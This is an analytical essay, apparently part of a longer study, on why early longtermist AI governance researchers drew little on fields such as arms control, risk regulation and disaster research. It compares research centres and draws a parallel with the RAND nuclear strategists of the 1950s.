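In the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe called for a social science of the AI revolution. When Wiblin suggested that the world needed it fast, Dafoe replied that "we don't know how quickly we need it", but that people should not dawdle. He cited a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of machines being better than humans at every task at about 10% within 10 years and about 30% within 25.

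In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser wrote about an "AI crunch time" when people might make the most important decisions. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

These timelines were short by the standards of many AI researchers. Grace's notes quote Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared working on evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars. But the timelines still left enough time for a good deal of reading.

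Urgency affected what people worked on. Dafoe had planned to turn to AI once he had tenure, but decided in 2016 not to wait, after AlphaGo showed how well a machine could play the board game Go. Open Philanthropy saw urgency as a reason to build the field early. Daniel Dewey explained in *Potential risks from advanced AI* that Open Philanthropy expected better outcomes if specialists had already spent years working on the problem and criticising each other's work.

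Muehlhauser's 2021 post likewise advised most people who wanted to work on strategy to first study many relevant topics, talk to experienced researchers and, ideally, work both in a government and at a leading AI company. That could easily take a decade, which suggests Muehlhauser thought there was time to read.

The clearest statements that haste discourages scholarship come from technical AI safety, several years after the early governance research. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expected AI to take off within two years might feel there was no time to stand around writing. Marius Hobbhahn compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. But Hilton was describing a hypothetical person, and both men were talking about writing and publishing. Neither said he had stopped reading other people's work. Few governance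 researchers before 2021 expected AI to take off that soon.

### When skipping the review pays

Suppose a researcher expects a project on inspecting data centres to take 12 months. She could first spend 2 months reading, and there is a probability p that she would find the answer already published. If she finds it, she is done after 2 months, and otherwise after 14. On average, reading first takes

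2p + 14(1 − p) = 14 − 12p months.

This is less than 12 months if p is greater than 1/6. With an even chance of finding the answer, she needs 8 months on average, and with a 5% chance she needs 13.4. The deadline doesn't change these averages.

The deadline does affect her chance of finishing in time. If a government will decide in 13 months, she can be sure of finishing only if she starts the project at once. If she reads first, she will be too late unless she finds the answer in the library. The table shows her chances with other deadlines.

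| Time until the deadline | Chance of success if she starts at once | Chance if she reads first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 12 months | 0 | p |
| 12 to 14 months | 1 | p |
| Over 14 months | 1 | 1 |

A deadline is therefore a good reason to skip the review only if it is between 12 and 14 months away. If it is sooner, she can't finish the project anyway and can only hope that someone else has already done it.

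She may not know when the deadline is. Suppose it is equally likely to fall in any month of the next 20 years. Reading first helps if the deadline falls in the 10 months between months 2 and 12 and the library has the answer. It hurts if the deadline falls in the 2 months between months 12 and 14 and the library doesn't have it. Reading first is better if 10p > 2(1 − p), which again means p > 1/6.

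If the 10% chance in Dafoe's survey is spread evenly over 10 years, the chance that the machines arrive in any particular two-month period is about 1 in 600. A researcher who took those odds seriously had little reason to fear that a two-month literature review would make her work too late. Her real deadlines were probably more ordinary, such as the end of a fellowship or the date of a conference. If one of those left no time for a review, the cause was how people organise research rather than the approach of dangerous AI.

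A literature review seldom turns up a complete answer. More often it turns up a useful method or a failed attempt, or shows that the researcher has asked the wrong question. These benefits make reading more valuable than the calculation in the example suggests. On the other hand, a published answer may be wrong, or may not apply to a technology as new as AI. The example also treats a late report as worthless, although most lose their value gradually.

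It also assumes that the researcher knows p. Someone who has never opened a disaster research journal can only guess at p, and may guess too low because she has never come across anything useful from that field. She could get a better estimate by asking a specialist, which might take an afternoon.

Finally, several people can use the same review. If a two-month review serves ten projects of 12 months each, it takes only 0.2 months per project, and it saves time if the chance of finding an answer is above 1/60 per project. But the reviewer spends the whole two months on it, while her colleagues get most of the benefit. A group can therefore read too little even if each member chooses sensibly. A funder or research director could pay someone to write the reviews.

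### Neglected by whom?

Effective altruists often use Open Philanthropy's three tests to estimate roughly how much good an extra dollar would do. They multiply a problem's importance, or scale, by its neglectedness and its tractability (how much of the problem, say, doubling the effort would solve).

Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, uses poverty to illustrate neglectedness. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, and all countries together spend less than $200 billion a year on foreign aid. About 40 million Americans live in relative poverty, and the United States spends $1.7 trillion on welfare. That is at most $250 per person globally and $42,500 per person in the United States. The comparison is crude, since neither kind of spending goes only to those people, but the gap is so large that a more careful estimate would probably still find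 one.

AI risk looked neglected too. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) estimated total funding for research on the risks from superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year. In a profile of the problem for the same organisation, Wiblin used a figure of $10 million and scored AI risk 8 out of 12 for neglectedness. He guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%.

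On these figures, an extra $1 million would increase the effort by 10% and remove roughly 0.1% of the risk. If people in other fields were already doing another $90 million of relevant work, the same $1 million would increase the total by only 1%. If doubling that larger total also reduced the risk by 1%, the extra money would remove about 0.01% of the risk, a tenth as much. Whether work on AI risk looks cost-effective therefore depends a lot on whose work counts as relevant.

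When people in the network counted who was working on AI risk, they usually included only those who used that name for their work. Open Philanthropy listed five organisations under the heading "Who else is working on this?" Four of them (MIRI, FHI, CSER and the Future of Life Institute) belonged to the existential risk network, and the fifth was Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. An institute where people had studied treaty verification for 30 years would not have appeared on such a list.

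That list covered AI risk as a whole. For governance alone, the closest thing to a count is Dafoe's remark in the 2018 interview that "almost a dozen of us" were working on it at his centre. Wiblin's impression was that very few people had thought about the subject two years earlier. Both were probably right about the governance of advanced AI, but far more people had studied how states inspect each other's weapons or how regulators deal with uncertain dangers.

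Counting only the people who work on AI governance makes sense for deciding where a new researcher would be most useful. If there are only a dozen, a thirteenth could make a big difference, however many people study nuclear treaties. But it is the wrong count for deciding what she should read, because writing on other subjects may help to solve a problem that nobody works on directly.

That mistake is not explicit in any of these texts. The investigation that listed five organisations also included the question of whether approaches from nuclear weapons policy could be adapted to AI. In his 2016 post, Karnofsky said he would like institutions with strong policy expertise to work on the subject, and worried that Open Philanthropy was in an "echo chamber" with its advisers and other effective altruists.

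Of all outsiders, however, Karnofsky most wanted to hear from AI researchers. His team had asked for 35 conversations with researchers in AI and machine learning and had held 25, and it had tried especially hard to find sceptics. The post doesn't describe a similar effort to hear from specialists in arms control or risk regulation. Perhaps Karnofsky thought, reasonably, that someone has to understand a technology before regulating it, but his search for missing expertise still seems to have focused mainly on one field.

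Muehlhauser's 2021 post comes closest to dismissing outsiders' research because of its framing. He estimated that there were only a few thousand longtermists, people whose main concern is the very long-term future, and found it hard to design useful projects for anyone else, because thinking about the long term changes how people approach a question. By the same reasoning, a published study of verification might answer a slightly different question from the one a longtermist would ask. But he was writing about new research, and most of his governance grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, were not longtermists.

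The search for neglected problems probably had more influence on which topics people chose. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that so many people were already working for world peace that a few more would probably not make much difference. Someone who followed this advice would not become an arms control specialist. Garfinkel, who had considered a career in the philosophy of physics, recalled in *Fireside chat AI governance* that he joined AI governance because it seemed important and too few people were working on it.

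If a group chooses topics because they are neglected, its papers will have little closely related work to cite, even if everyone reads widely. The choice of topic may therefore explain some of the group's short reference lists. This explanation is more plausible for a paper on how AI might improve itself than for one on international inspections, where there was more earlier work to cite.

In the 2018 interview, Dafoe advised people entering AI governance to look over the whole field and choose something that suited their skills, rather than search for the single most neglected problem. His suggestions included diplomatic history, institutional design and international relations. Each has a large literature that newcomers who took his advice would have had trouble avoiding.

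### An appeal for scholarship

In *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship* (2011), written ten years before his post on AI governance, Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers to do more literature review. He drew on Yudkowsky's principle that people should study many sciences. Most readers, he wrote, had probably never heard of formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, even though they constantly discussed its main topics. He also criticised a post in which Yudkowsky had tried to explain procrastination from his own experience without first looking at the research. He advised people to ask which experts they could learn from before tackling a serious question in an unfamiliar subject, and said Wikipedia was a good enough place to start.

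This appeal came from a central figure in the network. Muehlhauser went on to run MIRI and then to lead Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance. It would be hard to explain why someone with these views rose so far if the community had simply been hostile to scholarship.

Most commenters seem to have agreed with him in principle, but some gave reasons people might not follow his advice. One pointed out that thorough scholarship takes a lot of time and said some might argue that a community like LessWrong would not exist if everyone had to master a subject before discussing it. This objection is about the time reading takes, and it would be just as strong without a deadline.

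Others doubted the reading would be worthwhile. One commenter concluded that 99.9% of philosophy was worthless, and Muehlhauser agreed that 99.9% of it was "very close to worthless". Another thought every field without regular empirical tests might be deeply confused. A third, who wrote papers for rich students at prestigious universities, called the soft sciences a muddle of garbage.

In the terms of the earlier example, these readers had set p close to zero. A researcher who does that will skip the review even if she has unlimited time. However, one commenter replied that he had first come across many of LessWrong's ideas in philosophy. Another suggested reading a doctoral thesis as an easy way into a new subject, because it usually begins with a survey of earlier work.

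The comments show that distrust of whole disciplines was acceptable on the forum in 2011. They are weak evidence about governance researchers, who were mostly different people working several years later. Distrust of soft subjects could explain why many of these researchers ignored STS, but not why they read a good deal of diplomatic history, which is just as soft. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe said that his colleagues were "engaging with those older literatures", and that many of them had read a lot about the early plans for international control of nuclear weapons.

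Dafoe's advice to beginners was less outward-looking. He told them to read everything they could, but the items he named were *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's writings, the community's informal publications and talks from effective altruism conferences. He added that more academic work was starting to appear. A beginner who followed this advice would have learned the group's views before anyone else's.

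By 2021, Muehlhauser was recommending more outside reading. His post on AI governance advised people to study how dangerous industries use "defence in depth", meaning several independent safeguards in case one fails. A long footnote cites work on nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aviation, mining, surgery and many other settings. At least one influential person was therefore following the advice of 2011, in a field close to the ones the group had neglected. It is unclear whether his readers consulted any of the works he cited.

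People in the group clearly talked about urgency and neglectedness, but it is much harder to show that either belief changed what they read. None of the governance researchers quoted here said they had skipped a literature because time was short or because they assumed it contained nothing useful. Both beliefs would also discourage every kind of reading about equally, so they can't easily explain why the group read about the Baruch Plan but seldom read disaster research.

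If urgency discouraged literature review, researchers who expected transformative AI by 2030 should have cited fewer outsiders than colleagues on similar topics who expected it in 2070. Many of them stated their timelines in public, so someone could still test this by comparing their bibliographies.

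## Did the established fields keep their distance too?

The causes considered so far all lie inside the group, but a defender can reply that contact also depended on the established fields. If arms control specialists and risk scholars did not want to discuss superintelligent machines, the group could hardly have written papers with them or hired them.

Outsiders may keep away because they think a subject is silly, fear for their careers, or are busy with something else. Only the first is a rejection, but all three leave a group short of partners.

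### What academics said about AI risk

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was one of the first scholars to set out what AI meant for American policy. His *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017) covered bias, the use of force, safety, privacy and lost jobs. He left the existential threat until the end and called the fear of it "oddly tenacious". The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win* (2017) highlighted his harshest remark, that predictions of an AI apocalypse came almost exclusively from people with no formal training in the field, such as Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom.

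That argument from credentials is weak. Calo admitted that he had no formal training in AI either, and that he had heard established computer scientists voice some version of the fear. The leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, also gave the example of a system designed to minimise human suffering, which might kill everyone because the dead don't suffer.

Calo's better argument was that AI already caused problems in courts and workplaces, and that attention to a remote threat took time away from them. He borrowed a phrase from the information scientist Solon Barocas, who feared "an AI Policy Winter". The phrase alludes to the "AI winter" of the late 1980s, when research funding dried up after the technology disappointed people. Presumably, policymakers who had prepared for an apocalypse that never came might lose interest in AI altogether.

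Don Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, made the same complaint about distraction in *Apocalyptomania*, listing autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance as problems more deserving of people's intelligence. He also objected to the reasoning behind the fear, arguing that every innovation carries some tiny risk of an unimagined cataclysm, so anyone who takes all such risks seriously could never accept a new technology. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks a minuscule chance of disaster justifies action, but it doesn't answer people who thought the chance was substantial, as many in the group did.

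Two critics are too few to represent six fields, and neither of them worked in arms control or disaster research. Calo's footnotes also show that although he dismissed the fear, he didn't avoid the people who held it. He thanked Miles Brundage and Helen Toner for sharing their thoughts, recommended Brundage's career guide as another view of AI policy, and cited a workshop that FHI held in February 2017 on malicious uses of AI. He also allowed that a remote chance of catastrophe might deserve some attention.

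AI researchers were often willing to talk, even though one would expect them to be the most irritated, and most of the conversations Karnofsky's team requested took place.

### What a junior scholar stood to lose

Talking to a group takes an academic an hour, but joining it may end her academic career. An assistant professor in the United States typically has about six years to earn a permanent post, and specialists in her discipline judge whether her publications deserve one. They would understand a paper on nuclear inspections, but a paper on inspecting a technology that did not exist yet might look like a hobby to them, and it would take her just as long to write.

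Dafoe originally planned to wait for tenure before he turned to AI, which fits this account. Matthew Scherer, who wrote one of the first long articles on regulating AI, was a practising attorney and did not have to satisfy a tenure committee. Calo already had an endowed post. But these are only three careers, and Calo's job security did not make him any keener on existential risk. A documented case of someone who lost a job or a grant over the subject would be better evidence.

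The risk was probably greater for a specialist considering a move to a place like FHI. After three years there, she might have had only two institute reports and a forum post to show a department of international relations. The group could therefore have struggled to recruit young specialists even if they found its questions fascinating. Still, this professional risk is much milder than the open hostility cryonicists met from cryobiologists.

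### Lawyers who wrote early

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, complained of "radio silence" from legal scholars about AI regulation, though he noted somewhat more work on robots. He didn't attribute the silence to contempt, and he gave several reasons why AI looked very hard to regulate. People could develop it with little visible equipment, in scattered places and from components not designed to fit together, and outsiders might not be able to spot a dangerous feature. Lawsuits address harm only after it happens, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

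Scherer nevertheless proposed a law creating an agency to certify AI systems as safe. If a certified system caused harm, its makers and operators would have limited liability, but those behind an uncertified one would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but would have a financial reason not to. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman left this kind of institution out of their model of an AI race.

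Scherer also drew on older research on risk regulation. In 1985 the lawyer Peter Huber wrote about "public risks", dangers that come from mass production, reach many people and lie largely outside each person's understanding or control. Early writers on public risks had nuclear power and pollution in mind, and Scherer added AI.

The group could easily have noticed this work. Scherer thanked Luke Muehlhauser and Daniel Dewey, both of whom worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, for comments on his drafts. He cited an article by Muehlhauser and Bostrom and a research agenda from MIRI. A draft of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* was online from the end of May 2015, well before the Oxford governance programme began. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, published *Is effective regulation of AI possible*, which welcomed the article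 before it was in print as a sign that someone was starting to fill a gap.

Scherer and Calo both read and cited the group. Finding out whether the group cited them in return would require counting the group's own references.

Other scholars soon joined them. *Regulating AI and machine learning* (Black and Murray, 2019) set out an agenda for regulating AI that drew on the history of earlier technologies. *Tackling problems, harvesting benefits* (2022), a systematic review of the regulatory debate, analysed a sample of 73 peer-reviewed articles from 2016 to 2020. Most of these scholars were probably not worried about extinction, but they wrote about who should regulate AI and how, which were also the governance group's questions. Indifference among lawyers and regulation scholars is therefore a poor explanation for the group's lack of contact with them by the end of the decade.

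### International relations and arms control

Indifference is more plausible in international relations. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that research on the subject was "still in its infancy". Most scholars of AI governance had studied national rules. Those who looked at the global level had mainly described developments or offered policy advice, and few had tried to explain why governments and international bodies chose the rules they did.

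Scholars of international institutions kept their distance because they need institutions to study, and before about 2019 there were hardly any for AI. Political scientists who ignored the global governance of AI in 2016 may have had nothing against the subject. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that lists 154 AI governance initiatives launched by national authorities from 2015 to 2021 and 166 launched by international organisations. International organisations did not overtake national authorities as the main source until 2020.

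The same article shows that outsiders read the group's work once they became interested. It cites at least a dozen works by people in or close to the group, including Dafoe's agenda, Ding's report on China, Leung's thesis and the study of the Baruch Plan. Several had not been published in a journal, so institute reports eventually reached some outsiders. Tallberg and colleagues name two exceptions to the general neglect, one of which is a 2021 work by Matthijs Maas, whom they call a pioneer. The group was ahead of the established field on this subject and had few outsiders to cite.

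Tallberg and colleagues, Scherer and the early governance researchers were all announcing research agendas, so they had a reason to describe the field as unstudied. Whether it was also depends on what counts as AI governance. Security scholars had been writing about military AI for years, and governments were already negotiating over autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. An Oxford researcher who wanted to meet arms control specialists in 2018 could have started with the people who followed those talks.

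Nobody seems to have published a similar review for arms control or STS as a whole, so it is hard to say how much scholars in either field had written about advanced AI. Tallberg and colleagues, six scholars of politics and law, name STS as a source of further insight but leave it aside. Critics accuse the governance group of much the same thing, but Tallberg and colleagues tell readers what they omitted and name a book to start with.

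### Engagement without integration

Two communities may be well aware of each other and still not learn much from each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics. It distinguishes whether people engage with their disagreement from whether they build anything together as a result, and describes four ways of handling such a divide.

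| Approach | Do people engage with the disagreement? | Do they integrate their work? |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes, mainly to discredit the other side | No |
| Disengagement | No | No |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | They share conferences but avoid the hard questions | Very little |
| Critical bridging | Yes, in good faith | Yes, on selected problems |

Citations are an imperfect measure of insularity because a scholar can cite a rival to dismiss them, as Calo did with Bostrom. Writing a paper together or hiring someone is better evidence of integration.

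Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers up to July 2025 to see which problems the two communities shared. The 1,770 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, which both began in 2018. Safety has no comparable conferences, so they took 383 papers from an earlier collection and another 1,397 from laboratories, individuals and research centres, including FHI, GovAI and CSER.

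They compared the vocabulary of the two sets and used a language model to measure how similar the abstracts were in meaning. One of them also sorted the papers by hand, labeling each with up to three kinds of risk and up to three kinds of remedy.

Ethics researchers wrote about discrimination, injustice and the people affected by automated decisions, while safety researchers wrote about robustness, adversarial attacks and systems that pursue the wrong goal. Ethics researchers often asked affected people to take part in their studies, which safety researchers almost never did. But both communities worried about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance. Their abstracts also converged over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper.

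The study did not measure citations, so it can't show that the communities were learning from each other. Their abstracts may have converged because both started to study the same language models, or, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest, because AI writing tools made everybody's prose more alike. They also warn that communities which coexist without engaging tend to rediscover each other's concepts, which would have made the abstracts converge too.

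They also did not measure how common each of the four approaches was, or which side was more to blame. Most of the safety papers are technical, and many appeared after 2021. Like the network of conference authors that Roytburg and Miller mapped, this is evidence about the early governance group's neighbours rather than the group itself. It still suggests that communities with overlapping concerns can remain distant even when both care about the subject.

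### Sixty people and six fields

The other rival explanation is that the group was too small to keep up with so many disciplines. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* gives a guess of about 60 people at the very end of the period, including those who developed policies, lobbied for them or built up the field as well as researchers.

Dividing these people among the six established fields gives some idea of the problem. The middle row of the table shows the result if half of them did research.

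| People available | Per field, if they did nothing else | Full-time equivalent per field, if each gave a tenth of their time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 12, about the size of Dafoe's centre in 2018 | 2 | 0.2 |

With a fifth of one person's time for all of disaster research, Dafoe's centre could not have attended the field's conferences, followed its debates and made friends there. It would have had to choose one or two fields, and arms control history and technology policy were sensible choices.

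A group is insular when a large share of its contacts are insiders. Being small limits how many outsiders a group can know, but it doesn't obviously raise that share. If anything, a small group should look outwards more, because it has few insiders to work with. Suppose the six fields had 1,000 researchers each. If one of the 60 insiders picked co-authors at random from her 59 colleagues and these 6,000 outsiders, she would pick a colleague about 1% of the time. For half of her co-authors to be colleagues, she would have to be about 100 times as likely to choose any given colleague as any given outsider.

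Researchers may well write more often with close colleagues, since they meet them every day. But that would be due to their shared office, funder and outlook, and would have little to do with how small their organisations were. Size also does little to explain whom they cited. The 2013 paper on AI races drew mostly on authors from FHI and MIRI, two tiny organisations that had published only a small part of the existing work on races or dangerous technologies. A narrow topic can explain such a reference list better than a small staff can.

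Reading a field's work also takes far fewer people than making friends with its researchers. If a useful review of one field takes two months, as in the earlier example, one person could review six fields in a year. That is under 2% of a year's work for a group of 60 people, and about 8% for a group of a dozen, or one month each. Maas later surveyed the literature on advanced AI governance by himself.

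### Which signs the rivals explain

The two rival explanations cover different parts of the pattern.

| Sign of insularity | Indifferent outsiders | A small group |
|---|---|---|
| Few references to outsiders | Only where outsiders had written nothing relevant | Explains missing fields, but not a high share of insiders |
| Few outside co-authors | Yes, since both sides have to agree | Partly, since few people could make contacts |
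| Few outside hires | Partly, since specialists have to apply | Partly, since there were few vacancies |
| Little work in outsiders' journals | Partly, if referees dismissed the topic | Hardly, since one person can submit a paper |

Indifference in the established fields best explains why the group had few outside co-authors. It also explains why few outside referees gave the group useful comments, since a specialist who thinks a topic is absurd won't read a draft closely. Hiring is harder to explain this way, because specialists in arms control, intelligence and military law joined CSET, a well-funded institution in Washington, as soon as it offered them jobs. Perhaps they would have refused to move to a philosophy institute in Oxford, but more because of the offer than because they lacked interest in AI.

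Both rival explanations are weakest at explaining the group's references, because nobody needs permission to read or cite a book. The research that critics say the group missed, on vulnerability to disasters or the limits of forecasting, was mostly decades old and had nothing to do with AI, so its authors' opinion of superintelligence could not have made it less useful. When researchers in a field are unfriendly, their work is somewhat harder to read, because a newcomer may not know where to start and may find no one willing to tell her. She could then need a few extra weeks with a textbook, but that can't explain why a whole discipline was absent from the group's reading for sixteen years.

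## Which explanations survive comparison with other groups and fields?

Other groups had some but not all of the proposed causes of insularity, so comparing them can help tell the explanations apart. For example, if having a single rich patron makes researchers insular, other groups with one should be insular too, whatever they study.

### What each explanation predicts

The six explanations lead to different expectations:

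- If training narrows reading, centres that recruit from different disciplines should draw on different fields, even when the same funder pays for them.
- If a dominant funder and its network close a field, centres with the same funder should look alike, and a centre should change when its funder does.
- If in-house reports cut researchers off, centres that rely on them should be more closed than centres that write for journals.
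- If urgency discourages reading, researchers who expect a crisis soon should cite less widely than those who don't. If the search for neglected problems is to blame, the same researchers should cite less widely on neglected topics than on crowded ones.
- If a group is insular because it is small, the smallest centres should be the most insular.
- If the established fields were indifferent to advanced AI, every centre should have found it about equally hard to work with them.

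It is easy to confirm the prediction about training accidentally, through circular reasoning. Hiring outsiders is itself a sign of openness, so a centre full of former diplomats is open by definition, and their training in diplomacy doesn't explain why. A better test is to look at what they read and whom they wrote with after they arrived.

### Four centres

The table compares four centres, with FHI in two rows because its main funder and some of its staff changed around 2017. Entries in italics are judgements based on a centre's best-known people and publications. Nobody has counted the references of all four.

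| Centre | Staff training | Main funder | Usual outlet | Stance on urgency | Visible use of established fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005–2016 | Philosophy, mathematics, computer science | Oxford Martin School | Journals, later also its own reports | *Start early, though the danger may be decades away* | *Some risk research, little of it applied to AI* |
| FHI with its governance group, 2017–2021 | The same, plus political science | Open Philanthropy | *Its own reports, some journals* | *Urgent, but with no fixed date* | History of arms control and technology; *little disaster research* |
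| CSET, from 2019 | Security, intelligence, law, Chinese studies | Open Philanthropy | *Its own reports* | *Concerned with current policy, wary of hasty regulation* | *Security studies and technology policy* |
| CSER, from 2012 | *Natural sciences, social sciences and humanities* | *Several foundations and private donors* | *Journals and reports* | *Many risks, with AI deadlines less prominent* | Disaster research; *some foresight* |
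| GCRI, from 2011 | Geography and engineering; *risk analysis* | *Private donors, mostly small sums* | *Journals* | *Many risks, no particular deadline for AI* | Earth-system science; *risk analysis* |

Comparing CSET with the Oxford governance group is the best test of whether funding explains the insularity. The two shared a dominant funder, worked in the same years and mostly published their own reports, but CSET employed people who had worked in arms control and intelligence. So neither a dominant funder nor in-house publication is enough to make a group insular.

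The two centres also differed in how freely they could spend their money. According to Sandberg, much of Open Philanthropy's large 2018 grant to FHI stayed unspent, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to process appointments and froze hiring from 2020. An institute that can't appoint people may look insular even if its director and funder want to hire outsiders. Georgetown evidently let CSET recruit much faster.

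FHI's history is a second test, because the institute changed funders. Sandberg reports that from 2005 to 2016 about 60% of its money came from the Martin School, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. The AI race model dates from 2013, so the narrow reading predates Open Philanthropy's funding.

The conditions attached to the money may have mattered more than the funder's opinions. In its early years, when money was short, FHI had to win academic grants, and outside faculty sat on the panels that approved its researchers. Sandberg quotes an online commenter who complained that chasing academic money forced FHI to work on less relevant problems. Open Philanthropy's grants removed much of this pressure. People at FHI saw that as a gain, but the pressure had also given them a reason to write for people who didn't share their interests.

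### The same people on different topics

In 2010, FHI researchers published in *Risk Analysis* and the *Journal of Risk Research*, two journals in the field they supposedly ignored. In one of these papers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that when a calculation shows a disaster to be extremely unlikely, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be much larger than the calculated risk.

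Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the planet. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance that their argument is wrong, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of one in 10 million, 100 times the original figure. Ord and his colleagues used this reasoning to criticise earlier accelerator safety studies, so they must have read them.

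Bostrom co-wrote a paper in *Risk Analysis* on why survivors who study past catastrophes may underestimate how common such catastrophes are. Three years later he co-wrote a paper modeling an AI race, which cited nothing on arms control. His degrees and FHI's main funder, the Martin School, were the same both times, so neither his training nor the funding can explain why he wrote for risk specialists only the first time.

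The topics were different, however. Physicists had already studied accelerator safety, whereas a race to build superintelligent machines looked like a subject with no literature. This contrast fits the prediction about neglected problems better than anything else in the comparison of centres. The evidence is still only a handful of papers, though, and publishing in a risk journal doesn't prove that the authors read widely in it.

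The examples of CSER and GCRI weaken the two rival explanations. GCRI seems to have had closer ties to risk research and earth-system science than FHI did, even though GCRI never had more than a handful of researchers and FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. All four centres also faced the same established fields, so if disaster researchers had no interest in existential risk, CSER should have found their ideas as hard to use as FHI did.

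People in these fields may have treated the centres differently. They were probably more responsive to a Washington think tank run by a former intelligence official than to a philosophy institute with a bestseller about superintelligence.

The contrast between FHI and CSER is also one of degree. Sandberg calls them sibling institutes and lists a 2020 FHI paper on preventing, responding to and withstanding threats of extinction, an approach close to that of disaster researchers. In 2021, people from both centres helped to write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, so the two centres aren't fully independent cases.

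### RAND's economists

The civilian nuclear strategists of the 1950s faced nearly all the conditions that critics blame for insularity in AI governance. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that the US Air Force had set up and largely paid for. Many were economists or mathematicians. They wrote in-house reports, and they believed a mistake could destroy their country within hours.

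Bernard Brodie, who had made his name as a historian of naval technology, had been at RAND since 1950. In *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy* (1965), he traced the ideas behind US defence secretary Robert McNamara's policies to a small group around Albert Wohlstetter with "an exceptionally strong in-group cohesion". Its members were somewhat cut off, personally and intellectually, from most of their colleagues.

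Brodie's 1965 complaint was narrower than the one he is usually remembered for, that economists ignored history. William Kaufmann, a member of the group, had written that America's opponents had often done forbidden things despite the direst nuclear threats, and concluded that the country needed larger conventional forces. Brodie asked which occasions Kaufmann meant. The United States had made no such threat during the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, and Brodie thought the evidence showed that Stalin had been determined to avoid a war.

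Brodie considered the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the gravest failure of deterrence, and it came after the Kennedy administration had already built up its conventional forces. McNamara himself told Congress that Khrushchev had backed down because he faced the full power of the United States, including its nuclear weapons. The group's case for a costly policy therefore depended partly on a claim about the past that Brodie believed a closer look at the record would have refuted.

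He was not a neutral judge, since he had already published his own attack on the conventional build-up and his evidence about Stalin was in a paper he had not yet published. He acknowledged that the group's view might be correct, though he thought it far from self-evident.

Brodie had once wanted strategists to learn from economists. Zellen (2015), in *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb*, summarises a 1949 article in which Brodie argued that strategy, like economics, is about using limited resources efficiently, and that ideas such as diminishing returns might help generals avoid expensive mistakes. He thought the military had produced too few significant books on strategy to fill a five-foot shelf. So at least one strategist had hoped for outsiders like the economists who came to RAND. There was little strategic theory for them to neglect, though there was a great deal of history.

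### What set Wohlstetter's group apart

The most useful comparison is between Wohlstetter's group and the rest of RAND. Everyone there had the same patron, could write the same kinds of report and faced the same nuclear threat. If the group was more closed than its colleagues, none of those conditions can explain the difference.

Shared training explains only part of the RAND group's insularity. Brodie wrote that all the people he had named were originally economists except Kaufmann, although Wohlstetter had studied mathematical logic. Kaufmann, a political scientist specialising in international relations, was nevertheless a dedicated follower. Charles Hitch, an economist, was close to the group but mostly interested in other things. Friendship and a shared cause fit these exceptions better than shared training does. According to War on the Rocks, Kaufmann remarked that the group's preference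 for aiming at military targets instead of cities had become a "developed theology" at RAND.

The patron did influence how people at RAND talked. Zellen describes a quarrel that began in 1954, when Brodie praised a colleague's paper but doubted that anyone at the Pentagon would understand it. Brodie thought issuing it as a RAND report would be mostly a courtesy, and that the paper deserved to appear in the journal *World Politics*.

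Hans Speier, a superior, reprimanded Brodie, writing that RAND's staff should never suggest that people intelligent enough to finance RAND couldn't follow its research. Brodie asked in reply whether the military's intellectual shortcomings were a forbidden subject even in private letters. But Speier didn't object to publishing in *World Politics*, so long as there was also a version that officials could understand. Dependence on the Air Force made RAND's staff careful about offending it, much as Cremer and Kemp's colleagues worried about offending Open Philanthropy, but it didn't keep RAND's work out of journals.

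The Air Force, which funded RAND, did not dictate its researchers' conclusions either. Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* credits early RAND reports with forcing the Air Force to rethink several crucial assumptions. McNamara's advisers from RAND later pressed for larger conventional forces, a policy that much of the military disliked.

The strategists achieved a lot despite their narrowness. McNamara adopted a philosophy very close to that of Wohlstetter's group, and two of the group's members, Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven, joined his staff. *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a chapter on social science and nuclear policy, argues that academics influenced strategy more by shaping how presidents and their advisers thought about nuclear weapons than through war plans. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that the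 strategists had no political answers, but called their impact on defence thinking enormous and in many ways beneficial.

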